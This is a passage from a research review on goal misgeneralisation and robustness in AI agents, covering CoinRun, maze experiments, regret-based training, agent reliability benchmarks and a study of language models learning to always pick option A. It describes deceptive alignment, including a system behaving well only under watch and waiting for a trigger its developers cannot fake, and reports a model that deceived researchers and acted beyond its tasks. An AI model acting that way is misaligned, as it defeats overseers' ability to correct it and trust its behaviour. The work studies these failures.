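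Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this objection in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between an intended goal U and another goal Ũ if exactly the same policies are best for both in every training situation. Suppose that pursuing Ũ in some other situation would lead to very bad results by U's standard. If the training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that competently pursues Ũ in that situation. The paper's example is an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, which are always right. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two goals differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot, where people most need the system's help.

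The theorem establishes a possibility but not its probability. It also assumes a training method that favours no agent over others that do equally well in training, whereas every real method favours some rules over others. Developers who understood those biases could perhaps use them to steer training towards the intended goal. Alternatively, Friedl and colleagues suggest basing part of the feedback on methods that examine a system's internal workings. Collecting more demonstrations of skill in the same ambiguous situations would not help.

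Plaut, who wants agents to ask for help when they are unsure, sees the ambiguity of goals as a reason to do robustness research, provided that the research concentrates on recognising uncertainty and acting cautiously. This ambiguity does not justify expecting much from research that only makes the coffee robot's arm steadier.

### Separating skill from goal

The objection also takes for granted that people can tell a failure of skill from a failure of goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cast doubt on this while studying how an AI system might learn what humans want by watching them. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. Its policy is

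π = p(R)

An observer sees only a system's policy, which is how it acts in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, there is some planner (a procedure for turning rewards into actions) that would produce that policy from that reward function. The maze agent that walks to red objects may have the goal of reaching red objects and be good at finding them, or it may have the goal of reaching doors and be bad at recognising them.

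Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not settle what an agent wants. Suppose a planner p turns a reward function R into a policy p(R), and define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), which is the original policy. An agent that loves doors and plans perfectly therefore behaves exactly like one that hates doors and plans as badly as possible, and the second description is hardly more complicated than the first. Some descriptions are even simpler but useless, such as that the agent wants to do whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing sensibly requires assumptions about the agent's wants or its rationality that observation alone cannot supply.

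Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an agent's beliefs add a further uncertainty. In their example, a competent medical AI system has the known goal of choosing whichever of two treatments gives the better average result, and it has learned exactly what each does for ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one level. Two explanations of how the disease works fit everything observed so far, and the system could believe either. Under one, the first treatment succeeds for 80% of these new patients and the second for 20%, while under the other the figures are 40% and 80%. Nobody could therefore predict the system's choice from its past behaviour, even though its goal and competence are known.

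A commenter on *2-D Robustness* asked why anyone should keep two measures of robustness if behaviour cannot be split into skill and goal. The reply was that Armstrong and Mindermann rule out the split only when no further assumptions are made, and that people routinely have further information. Researchers can get some by fine-tuning the system or trying a new prompt. If a few examples are enough to send the maze agent to blue doors, it probably already had the skill and was using it for something else. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a related method. It measures what an agent can do in controlled tests, then compares the agent's behaviour elsewhere with the best those abilities allow.

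Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and researchers have to decide how specifically to describe the goal before they can test for it. They have good guesses about animals' basic drives, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is unclear which drives, if any, to assume for language models.

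These criticisms weaken the claim that every failure clearly belongs to one type or the other, but they weaken the practical worry less. The expected-loss example still works if c is the chance that a system acts competently in a new situation, and g is the chance that, when it does, the result is one people wanted. Observers can often judge both from the results without settling what the system's goals really are. For example, an agent that repeatedly walks without trouble to the wrong room has a different problem from one that bumps into walls.

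### Hidden goals and the shift from watched to unwatched

Plaut argues that a misaligned goal matters only because it predicts misaligned behaviour. An agent that wants to make paperclips whatever the harm, but never has a chance to break the law, may act just as its designers hoped. Plaut therefore counts deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only while supervised, as a failure under distribution shift.

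Hubinger and colleagues use a simple example to explain why a system with the wrong goal might behave well in training. A robot moves around a grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and the developers can correct it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change its goal and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they will leave its goal alone and it can go to B on the remaining three. The robot therefore does best by its own goal if it behaves well in training. To follow this plan, it must care about what happens after its developers' corrections, understand what they are selecting for, and expect the threat of correction to end.

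They agree with Plaut that the harm becomes visible mainly after a shift, but they write that "the underlying problem is not the distributional shift itself". In their view, the problem is that the system never acquired the intended goal. The two descriptions are compatible, and which is more useful depends on whether thinking of deception as a shift helps researchers find a remedy.

The usual remedy, training on examples from the new conditions, does not work for a system's unwatched behaviour, because developers would have to watch the behaviour to score it. They can only stage situations that look unwatched, and the system may recognise that they are staged. Even catching a deceptive system might not help, because the correction might teach it to plan better and avoid detectable mistakes instead of changing its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in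 Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point that good performance becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, since behaving well may also serve a system with other goals.

Developers might instead try to remove every difference a system could detect between training and use. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this is feasible. It would mean never giving the system a truly new problem, and subtle differences would remain, such as how long it has been running or how many memories it has accumulated. A system could even wait for a sign its developers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise at the time of training. And a system that could not tell training from use might still gamble by occasionally misbehaving at random.

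Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He answers that his methods belong earlier, in the training that shapes the agent's goals. If developers can build an agent that is uncertain about its true objective, it has a reason to ask for help, because people's answers help it learn what that objective is. That would make caution part of the agent's goals, which a warning system added to a finished product could not do. But the agent's willingness to defer would itself have to carry over from training to use, and developers could not observe it directly when they weren't monitoring the agent.

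## The objection that the work would be done anyway

Robustness research may make AI systems safer, but extra work on it adds little if companies would do the same work anyway. Critch's 2020 ratings quantify this objection. Critch gave each of the ten research areas a score out of ten for its helpfulness against extinction-level risks, and three more for how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. The table gives scores for five of the areas.

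| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning teaches systems what people want. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of agents and their decisions, interpretability research tries to explain how models work internally, and accountability research tries to make AI systems and their makers answerable for what they do.

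Critch gave two reasons for the low helpfulness score. Companies would mostly use progress on OOD robustness to deploy more AI products sooner, and researchers in the field seldom think at length about society and human values, so they don't see the consequences of the technology they help to build. Critch based the neglect scores on the "myopic commercial incentives" that already push companies towards robustness. Critch made a partial exception for reinforcement learning, where robustness had been somewhat neglected but less so since 2015, partly because AI safety research had grown. So even on Critch's account, people worried about safety had done some robustness work that commercial incentives had not produced.

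Low neglect explains only part of the rating, since Critch expected interpretability to be almost as little neglected by 2030 and still gave it 8 for helpfulness. The ratings differ partly because of who wants the research. Customers already ask for products that work, but Critch values work that answers "governance demands", meaning pressure that comes from the public or governments and not from customers. A company can call such a demand impossible until researchers show how to meet it.

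### Release dates and reliability

Christiano replied that the argument depends on how companies decide when to release a system. In Critch's view, a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so better methods only bring the release forward. Suppose that level is 5 points, and reliability starts at 0 and rises by one point a year. The company releases the system after five years. If research adds 4 points, the company releases it after one year, still with a reliability of 5.

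Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose speed also rises by a point a year, and the company releases the system when reliability and speed add up to 10. Without the research, that happens after five years, with both at 5. With 4 extra points of reliability, it happens after three years, with reliability at 7 and speed at 3, so users get a slower but more reliable system two years earlier.

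A weight w, for how much reliability counts in the decision, connects the two models. Let t be the number of years, g the gain from research, r = t + g the system's reliability and s = t its speed. If the company releases the system when wr + (1 − w)s reaches Y, then on release day

t = Y − wg

r = Y + (1 − w)g

A share w of the gain goes into an earlier release and the rest into a more reliable system. Christiano's example has w = 0.5 and Y = 5, and Critch's model has w = 1. Critch answered that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. With w = 0.9, the same 4 points would bring the release forward by 3.6 years and make the released system only 0.4 points more reliable. Neither offered data on w. Critch considered an earlier release a reason to expect little direct benefit from the research, but not a reason to avoid it.

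Both models assume that the company can measure reliability before release. A method that improves behaviour only in rare emergencies that no test covers does not affect the release date, so users get the whole improvement. Research could also raise the level of reliability that companies or regulators require. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends minimum scores for releasing an agent, with stricter ones for agents that act without a person checking their work. Much of Critch's objection does not apply to this kind of work on measurement and standards, because it changes the requirement instead of helping companies meet the old one sooner.

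Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, disagreed with Critch about which risks matter most. Critch thought that commercial incentives would largely take care of robustness and of learning what people want, while governance would be much harder. Shah suspected that they agreed about the strength of the incentives, but he was more optimistic that governance would be adequate by default. He had estimated a 10% chance that AI systems trying to do the wrong thing would cause an existential catastrophe if nobody worked specifically to protect the long-term future. His estimate was that low mainly because of those incentives, but a 10% chance is still enormous, so there can be good reason to do more even when incentives are strong.

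### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision in 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra gives some evidence about how companies choose. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the decision and that the reason was safety. The company had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. It would reportedly have been much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

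If OpenAI had added up the model's qualities, that improvement might have outweighed the faults. Instead, a shortfall in one respect blocked the release, which is closer to Critch's model than to Christiano's. But the faults included deception, which is an alignment problem even if alignment covers only what a system is trying to do. So if the prospect of company funding counts against robustness research, it counts against some alignment research too. The case shows that a bar exists, but it is little evidence that the bar is high enough, because a company can apply it only to faults that its tests reveal.

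### When outside work replaces company spending

In 2026 a writer on AI safety extended the objection to safety work in general. Suppose a company spends money on safety until another dollar there would bring it no more commercial benefit than another dollar spent on capabilities, and it reaches that point after spending $100 million on making its agents dependable. If donors pay for $10 million of the same work and give it to the company, the company needs to spend only $90 million to reach the same point. It can put the other $10 million into building more powerful systems, and the total amount of safety work stays the same.

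The conclusion follows if the donated work is interchangeable with what the company would have bought, but research often isn't. A new method that makes reliability cheaper may leave the company with more of it than before, though Christiano and Critch disagreed about how much more. The writer also made exceptions for work with little commercial use, and for people who care about extinction risk, since they are less likely to cover up a problem in a way that produces a deceptive system.

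Another argument is that risk awareness works like a thermostat. Visible failures alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety work. That work reduces the failures, and concern fades. On this model, research that prevents small, visible failures also removes the warnings that would have prompted laws or company spending. The writer who makes this argument thinks such research could even be slightly harmful while AI systems are still too weak to take over, and recommends funding policy advocacy instead.

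This argument applies strongly to reliability research, because an agent's everyday mistakes are among the most visible failures. The argument also depends on people drawing the right lesson from those mistakes. A run of botched bookings may persuade the public that AI is incompetent, which is nearly the opposite of the warning the writer has in mind. The writer concedes that the response to failures can be late, too weak or too strong. It is hard to justify leaving known faults in place for such an uncertain benefit.

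### Neglected problems in a crowded field

Another reply is that a large field has room for less neglected work. One defender of adversarial robustness research expected 10,000 people to be working on AI safety by the end of the decade. A problem that does not deserve one of a dozen researchers may well deserve some of 10,000. The defender suggested limiting robustness research to 5% to 10% of the field, or 500 to 1,000 people, and worried that the topics then popular could not absorb so many newcomers.

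That answers the complaint that robustness is not the best topic, but not Critch's objection, since those 1,000 people would still add little if companies employed many more engineers on the same problems. To add more, the 1,000 would have to choose problems that companies and universities are not working on.

Hendrycks rates neglect in more detail in a co-written post, using a scale from one to three, where three is the most neglected. Adversarial robustness gets a one, but few people study it in large systems, because academics lack the computing power, and few study attacks whose form the defenders do not know beforehand. Calibration also gets a one, with perhaps three times as many researchers as OOD detection, but calibration under attack is "highly neglected". OOD detection gets a two. Its most cited paper had a little over 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more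 than 10,000. Training systems to avoid gaining unnecessary power gets a three, because only a handful of people worked on it.

These ratings are several years old and, like Critch's, are judgements. They show why a single score for the whole field can mislead. A company that sells a chatbot has good reason to make it cope with spelling mistakes, but less reason to prepare for an attacker far more capable than any that exists now.

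### Whether robustness improves with general ability

Companies might improve robustness without dedicated research, if models become more robust as they become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this for many safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models, including Llama-3 70B and others now far behind the best, and 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores into a table B with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found PC₁, the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Each model's capability score is its result on that combination:

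capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the test results. Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between the capability score and each safety score. It is 100% if the more capable of any two models is always the safer one, and −100% if it is always the less safe one. They called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

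| Safety measure (higher means safer) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Human preference, judged by AI models (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Human preference, judged by users' votes (Chatbot Arena) | 62% |
| Calibration, measured by Brier score | 96% |
| Calibration, measured by calibration error | 20% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Fixed set of adversarial questions (ANLI) | 82% |
| Fixed set of altered texts (AdvGLUE) | 66% |
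| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Resisting jailbreaks found by automated search (GCG) | −28% |

The two calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on one test of knowledge, not with the capability score. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to repeat whatever answer the user seems to favour, and more capable models were more sycophantic.

Whether more capable models had better adversarial robustness depended on the test. They did better on static benchmarks, which are fixed collections of difficult or altered examples, but were no better at resisting jailbreaks. The results for image classifiers also varied by test. Robustness had a 98% correlation with ordinary accuracy on a fixed set of naturally difficult photographs, but a −42% correlation under an attack that calculates small changes to each image. General arguments about robustness had not predicted this difference,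 and Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure such correlations instead of guessing them.

The two measures of calibration disagree because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Let c be a model's stated confidence and a(c) the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. Averaged over all answers,

Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c))

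The first term is the calibration error, squared. The second shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, however well calibrated it is. A model that is always 95% confident and right 85% of the time has a Brier score of 0.01 + 0.1275 = 0.1375. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident model scores better despite its worse calibration. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

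Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems that larger models will probably solve and work on those that will remain. This is a reasonable argument about neglect, but a high correlation with capability does not show that a property is unimportant. Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models, so it is 100% whether three increasingly capable models get a task right 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the time or 50.1%, 50.2% and 50.3% of the time. Even the first group may be far less reliable than a power station needs. The correlation also does not show why a property improves. The companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case the improvement depends on people continuing that work.

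A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything worthwhile, as the researchers point out. Their study left out out-of-distribution (OOD) detection because it lacked well-established benchmarks.

### Agent reliability since 2024

Newer evidence comes from agents far more capable than those chat models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, which required web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 0.2. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks.

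As in *Safetywashing*, the components behaved differently. Calibration improved noticeably and newer models broke fewer rules. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but some did worse when the researchers merely reworded a request. Consistency improved very little. The study measures it with

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of completing any task scores 0.04, although its average success rate is the same. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. The study's overall reliability score also uses the Brier score to measure how well agents predict their own failures, so even the small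 rise in reliability may partly reflect greater accuracy.

Other tests show the same gap between what agents can do and what they do every time. A computer-use agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten, according to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results for several models on the same 50 tasks under the same conditions. Repeated attempts gave different results on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest model and 46% for the least steady, so the inconsistency depends on the agent as well as the task.

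More capable agents are not necessarily more reliable when their tools fail. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested agents while making tool calls fail at random, up to 60% of the time. The agents still completed nearly as many tasks at least once in three attempts as they did without these failures, but far fewer in all three. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a higher score than GLM-5-Turbo, but its score fell by almost twice as much. However, *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) finds that newer models lose less performance over repeated attempts than earlier ones, some of which had lost almost half by the fourth attempt. The newer models' loss is still not negligible.

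Most of this evidence is about repeating the same task, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) warns that consistency on identical inputs is a different matter from robustness to changed ones. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, changed the conditions while keeping the tasks the same. They gave 16 models 618 tasks in a simulated set of apps, then added up to four everyday hazards to each:

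- a message from someone with no authority to change the task, such as a friend who asks for a different password
- an instruction planted in a record that the agent has to read
- a request to change something in an app that the task does not involve
- an error that leaves it unclear whether an action, such as a payment, went through

The average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The five models that did best without hazards lost 46.7 percentage points, and the five that did worst lost 24.5. Lia and Dipta emphasise that the strongest models lost the most, but those models also started with higher success rates. They fell from 92.9% to 46.3%, losing about half of their successes, while the weakest fell from 44.0% to 19.5%, losing slightly more than half. General ability therefore helped with the hazards overall, but not with every one. Stronger models recovered better from unclear errors,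 but they lost a larger share of their successes to messages from people without authority and to requests involving other apps.

Models with similar ability also differed greatly in how well they did once hazards were added. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 90.8% of tasks without hazards and 72.5% with them. Gemini 3.8 Flash started slightly higher, at 92.4%, and fell to 27.5%. These two models each had only one attempt per task, but the 45-point gap between them with hazards is too large to be chance. Something other than general ability caused it, perhaps how the companies trained them.

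Developers had already released these models, so any standard they apply to everyday reliability does not require agents to handle such hazards well. They do have a commercial reason to improve reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But strong demand does not guarantee quick progress. Hendrycks made the same point about Tesla, which had collected enormous amounts of driving data without solving robustness. If progress is slow because the problem is hard, extra research may be valuable even in a crowded field, provided it takes a new approach.

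Progress may also be slow because many customers can tolerate mistakes. Coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers check the code before using it. As agents do more work that nobody checks, companies will have more reason to make them reliable, which fits Critch's forecast that neglect would keep falling until 2030. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, so enough capability would eventually make separate work on consistency unnecessary. Agents are still far from that point, judging by their success rates under hazards.

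### Whether adversarial training makes models more capable

Adversarial training means finding inputs that make a model fail and training the model on them. One AI researcher, tired of conference posters claiming that this would help alignment, called it primarily a way to boost capabilities. Developers get a better product by training away the mistakes they notice, but the mistakes nobody noticed remain. The researcher added that training against one kind of attack often gives little protection against another. If this is right, companies have good reason to do adversarial training themselves, and it may speed up AI progress more than it improves safety.

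Hendrycks holds nearly the opposite view. In image recognition, almost no method for adversarial robustness improves general ability, and adversarial training "dramatically reduces" accuracy on ordinary images. Automatically generated text attacks do not help general ability much either. But Hendrycks allows that difficult examples written by people do seem to make language models more capable.

That exception largely reconciles the two views, because they concern different kinds of mistake. Ren and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Scores on ANLI, a test people wrote to fool the best language models of the time, rose with capability. But robustness to calculated changes in images fell as accuracy rose in a set of models, most of which had been adversarially trained to different strengths.

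The objection that companies will do the work anyway is strong for training on difficult questions that people write, because this training improves the product. The objection is weaker for defences that make a product less accurate. Companies have a reason to avoid these defences, but could become more willing to use them if outside researchers reduced the loss of accuracy.

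## Whether methods for better generalisation also work on goals

Many robustness methods aim to make skills carry over to new situations, and researchers can test whether these methods also make goals carry over. Video games are a convenient place to start because researchers know exactly what they rewarded and can change the game after training.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent's skill at getting past obstacles carried over, but instead of pursuing the intended goal, it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

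A program had already varied the training levels so that no agent could succeed by memorising a few routes. This is a standard way to make skills robust, and it worked. But the coin's position never varied, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made agents far less likely to run past the coin in testing, and larger shares helped more. The researchers counted deaths and stuck agents separately, so longer survival alone does not explain the improvement. They also accounted for agents that hit the coin by accident while running right. Shah and colleagues also tried more varied training on CoinRun and found that it prevented the failure.

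It was harder to say what the original agent had learned to pursue. One part of the agent chose its moves, and the other, called the critic, predicted how much reward would follow. The critic's predictions were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, which suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. If so, the agent should have stopped there, but when Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it got there.

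### Variety that separates one goal from another

In CoinRun, a little of the right kind of variety was enough, but a related experiment took much more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. They then trained other mice with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, and made the region larger step by step. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, but the mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

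Shah and colleagues found a case that didn't involve moving the goal. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each collision with a monster. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once they are gone. The researchers trained one agent in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in 200-step episodes. Agents often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps, but this one went on collecting shields it no longer needed and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

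The agent earned points for apples but never for shields, so its training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. But an agent that always preferred shields would have done well in short episodes, so training put little pressure on the agent to learn the difference.

More varied training can therefore correct a goal if it includes situations where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour. Developers have to think of those situations first. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler trained before the COVID-19 pandemic for a woman who usually met friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than arrange whatever she prefers, and nobody training it in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic. Shah and colleagues point out that a great many conditions, such as the absence of a pandemic, stay fixed throughout training.

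An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself by getting better at its task. In another of their games, an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could die out, it drove them to extinction and could not recover.

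### Searching for the worst cases

If developers can't list the situations that separate two goals, a program might find them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested this idea with another mouse in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). The cheese is in the top left corner in most of the mouse's training mazes and somewhere else in the remaining fraction α. The mouse can score between 0 and 1 in each maze.

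Ordinary training maximises the average score. A mouse that always goes to the corner does badly only in the fraction α of mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so it loses at most α on average. If α is 1%, the loss is at most 0.01. Real training never finds the perfect policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well produce a mouse that ignores cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose training may stop once a policy's average score is within ε of the best possible. Let β be the share of situations in use that distinguish the two goals, and let C be an amount by which a policy pursuing the wrong goal can fall short in each of those situations. If α ≤ ε, some policy scores well enough to pass training but pursues the wrong goal in use and loses more than βC on average. For example, if β = 1 and C = 0.9, a policy that looked nearly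 perfect in training would lose more than 0.9 of a possible 1 in use.

Their remedy replaces the average score with regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible score in a maze θ:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V(π, θ) is the average score of policy π in maze θ. Training then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

minimise over π: max over θ of G(π, θ)

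In practice, a second program called the adversary picks mazes where the mouse's regret is high, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

This works in theory because a policy that does the best thing in every maze has zero regret everywhere, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, the policy's regret is at most ε in every maze, and so in any mixture of mazes it might meet in use. It therefore no longer matters that the revealing mazes are rare. The proof assumes that the mouse can see the whole maze, and the guarantee is somewhat weaker if it can't.

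The experiments varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, the mice kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training mazes. That is five times the share that greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, so the amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In a second task, where the cheese was usually on a dish and the mouse could learn to go to the dish, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods all succeeded in the corner task at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The most advanced version, which edits mazes and calculates the best possible score exactly, avoided the failure in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested.

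In most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible score exactly. When the same method had to estimate it from the highest score the mouse had achieved, it did worse than ordinary training on the third task, collecting keys to open chests. Training levels usually had many chests and few keys. The levels that separated the two goals had few chests, so the mouse rarely scored highly in them by chance, and the method underestimated how much better the mouse could have done.

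This is the clearest evidence that a robustness method can work on goals. Researchers had promoted regret-based training as a way to learn from fewer examples and make skills robust, and here it also changed what the agent pursued. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to keep working as systems become more capable, because more capable systems should also make better adversaries.

The method works only if developers can create the revealing situation in training and score the behaviour correctly when it occurs. They can do both for cheese in a simulated maze, but the most worrying cases lack one or the other. Developers can't create a real chance to seize control in training, and they can't correctly score code whose bugs are too subtle for them to notice.

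### Goals that survive later training

These experiments also trained each agent in a single stage. Companies train language models in several stages, so a correction usually comes after a model has already learned something else. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an agent's first goal when it is later trained on a second. They trained 12 agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained 96 more to reach one object in the first stage and a different one in the second. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

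Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents were not wandering at random. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object did not have. When the two objects shared a feature, such as their shape, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second object. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

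Retraining an agent on the right goal may thus leave part of the wrong one in place, even if the agent behaves perfectly in its new training mazes. It is also hard to predict which features an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line followed colour. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

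Brown and Young did find enough regularity to build a simple predictive model. In it, a few numbers represent how much an agent values particular features, and these numbers change during each stage of training. The model predicted the agents' preferences well, including for types of training sequence not used to build it. A tool like this would be very useful to a company deciding how to train a language model, but so far it works on agents in 8-by-8 mazes.

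### A coin experiment for language models

In early 2026 Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models, but Shah and colleagues had published a small example in 2022. They showed the language model Gopher ten worked conversations in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It had apparently learned the goal of asking at least one question.

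Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, have since run an experiment much closer to CoinRun. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to train ten small language models on them. The correct answer was always option A. Every reward was therefore accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. For comparison, they trained the same models with the position of the correct answer shuffled. They tested every model on 135 new questions with shuffled answers.

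After this training, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 94% of the test questions and got 31% right, little better than guessing. After shuffled training, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. The larger models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family remained accurate, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

The models could still do the mathematics. In many cases, the reasoning they wrote out before answering reached the right number, but they then chose A anyway. The table shows how often this happened for five of the models, according to an AI judge that compared the reasoning with the correct solution. The last column is for models that Mishra and colleagues trained first with the correct answer always at A, then for another 200 steps with shuffled answers.

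| Model | Shuffled answers | Always A | Always A, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A stricter check, which looked only for the right number in the reasoning, gave lower figures, such as 19% for Qwen2.5 3B. By either measure, this is a failure of goal more than of skill, because a model that works out the answer and then gives another is clearly not failing for lack of ability, though it is debatable whether "choose A" counts as a goal.

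The habit also spread to 50 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the training, where Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after shuffled training. Mishra and colleagues then gave the model a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act in 84% of attempts when that was option A and never when it was option B. This was a single question, so it is not evidence that the model had acquired bad values, but it shows that a habit learned from correct answers to arithmetic can determine a model's answer to a moral question.

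Shuffling the answers later only partly fixed the problem. It worked well on the mathematics questions for some models, but in two of its three training runs, Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. Much as in Brown and Young's mazes, the correction worked on cases close to the new training data, but some of what the model had learned earlier persisted elsewhere.

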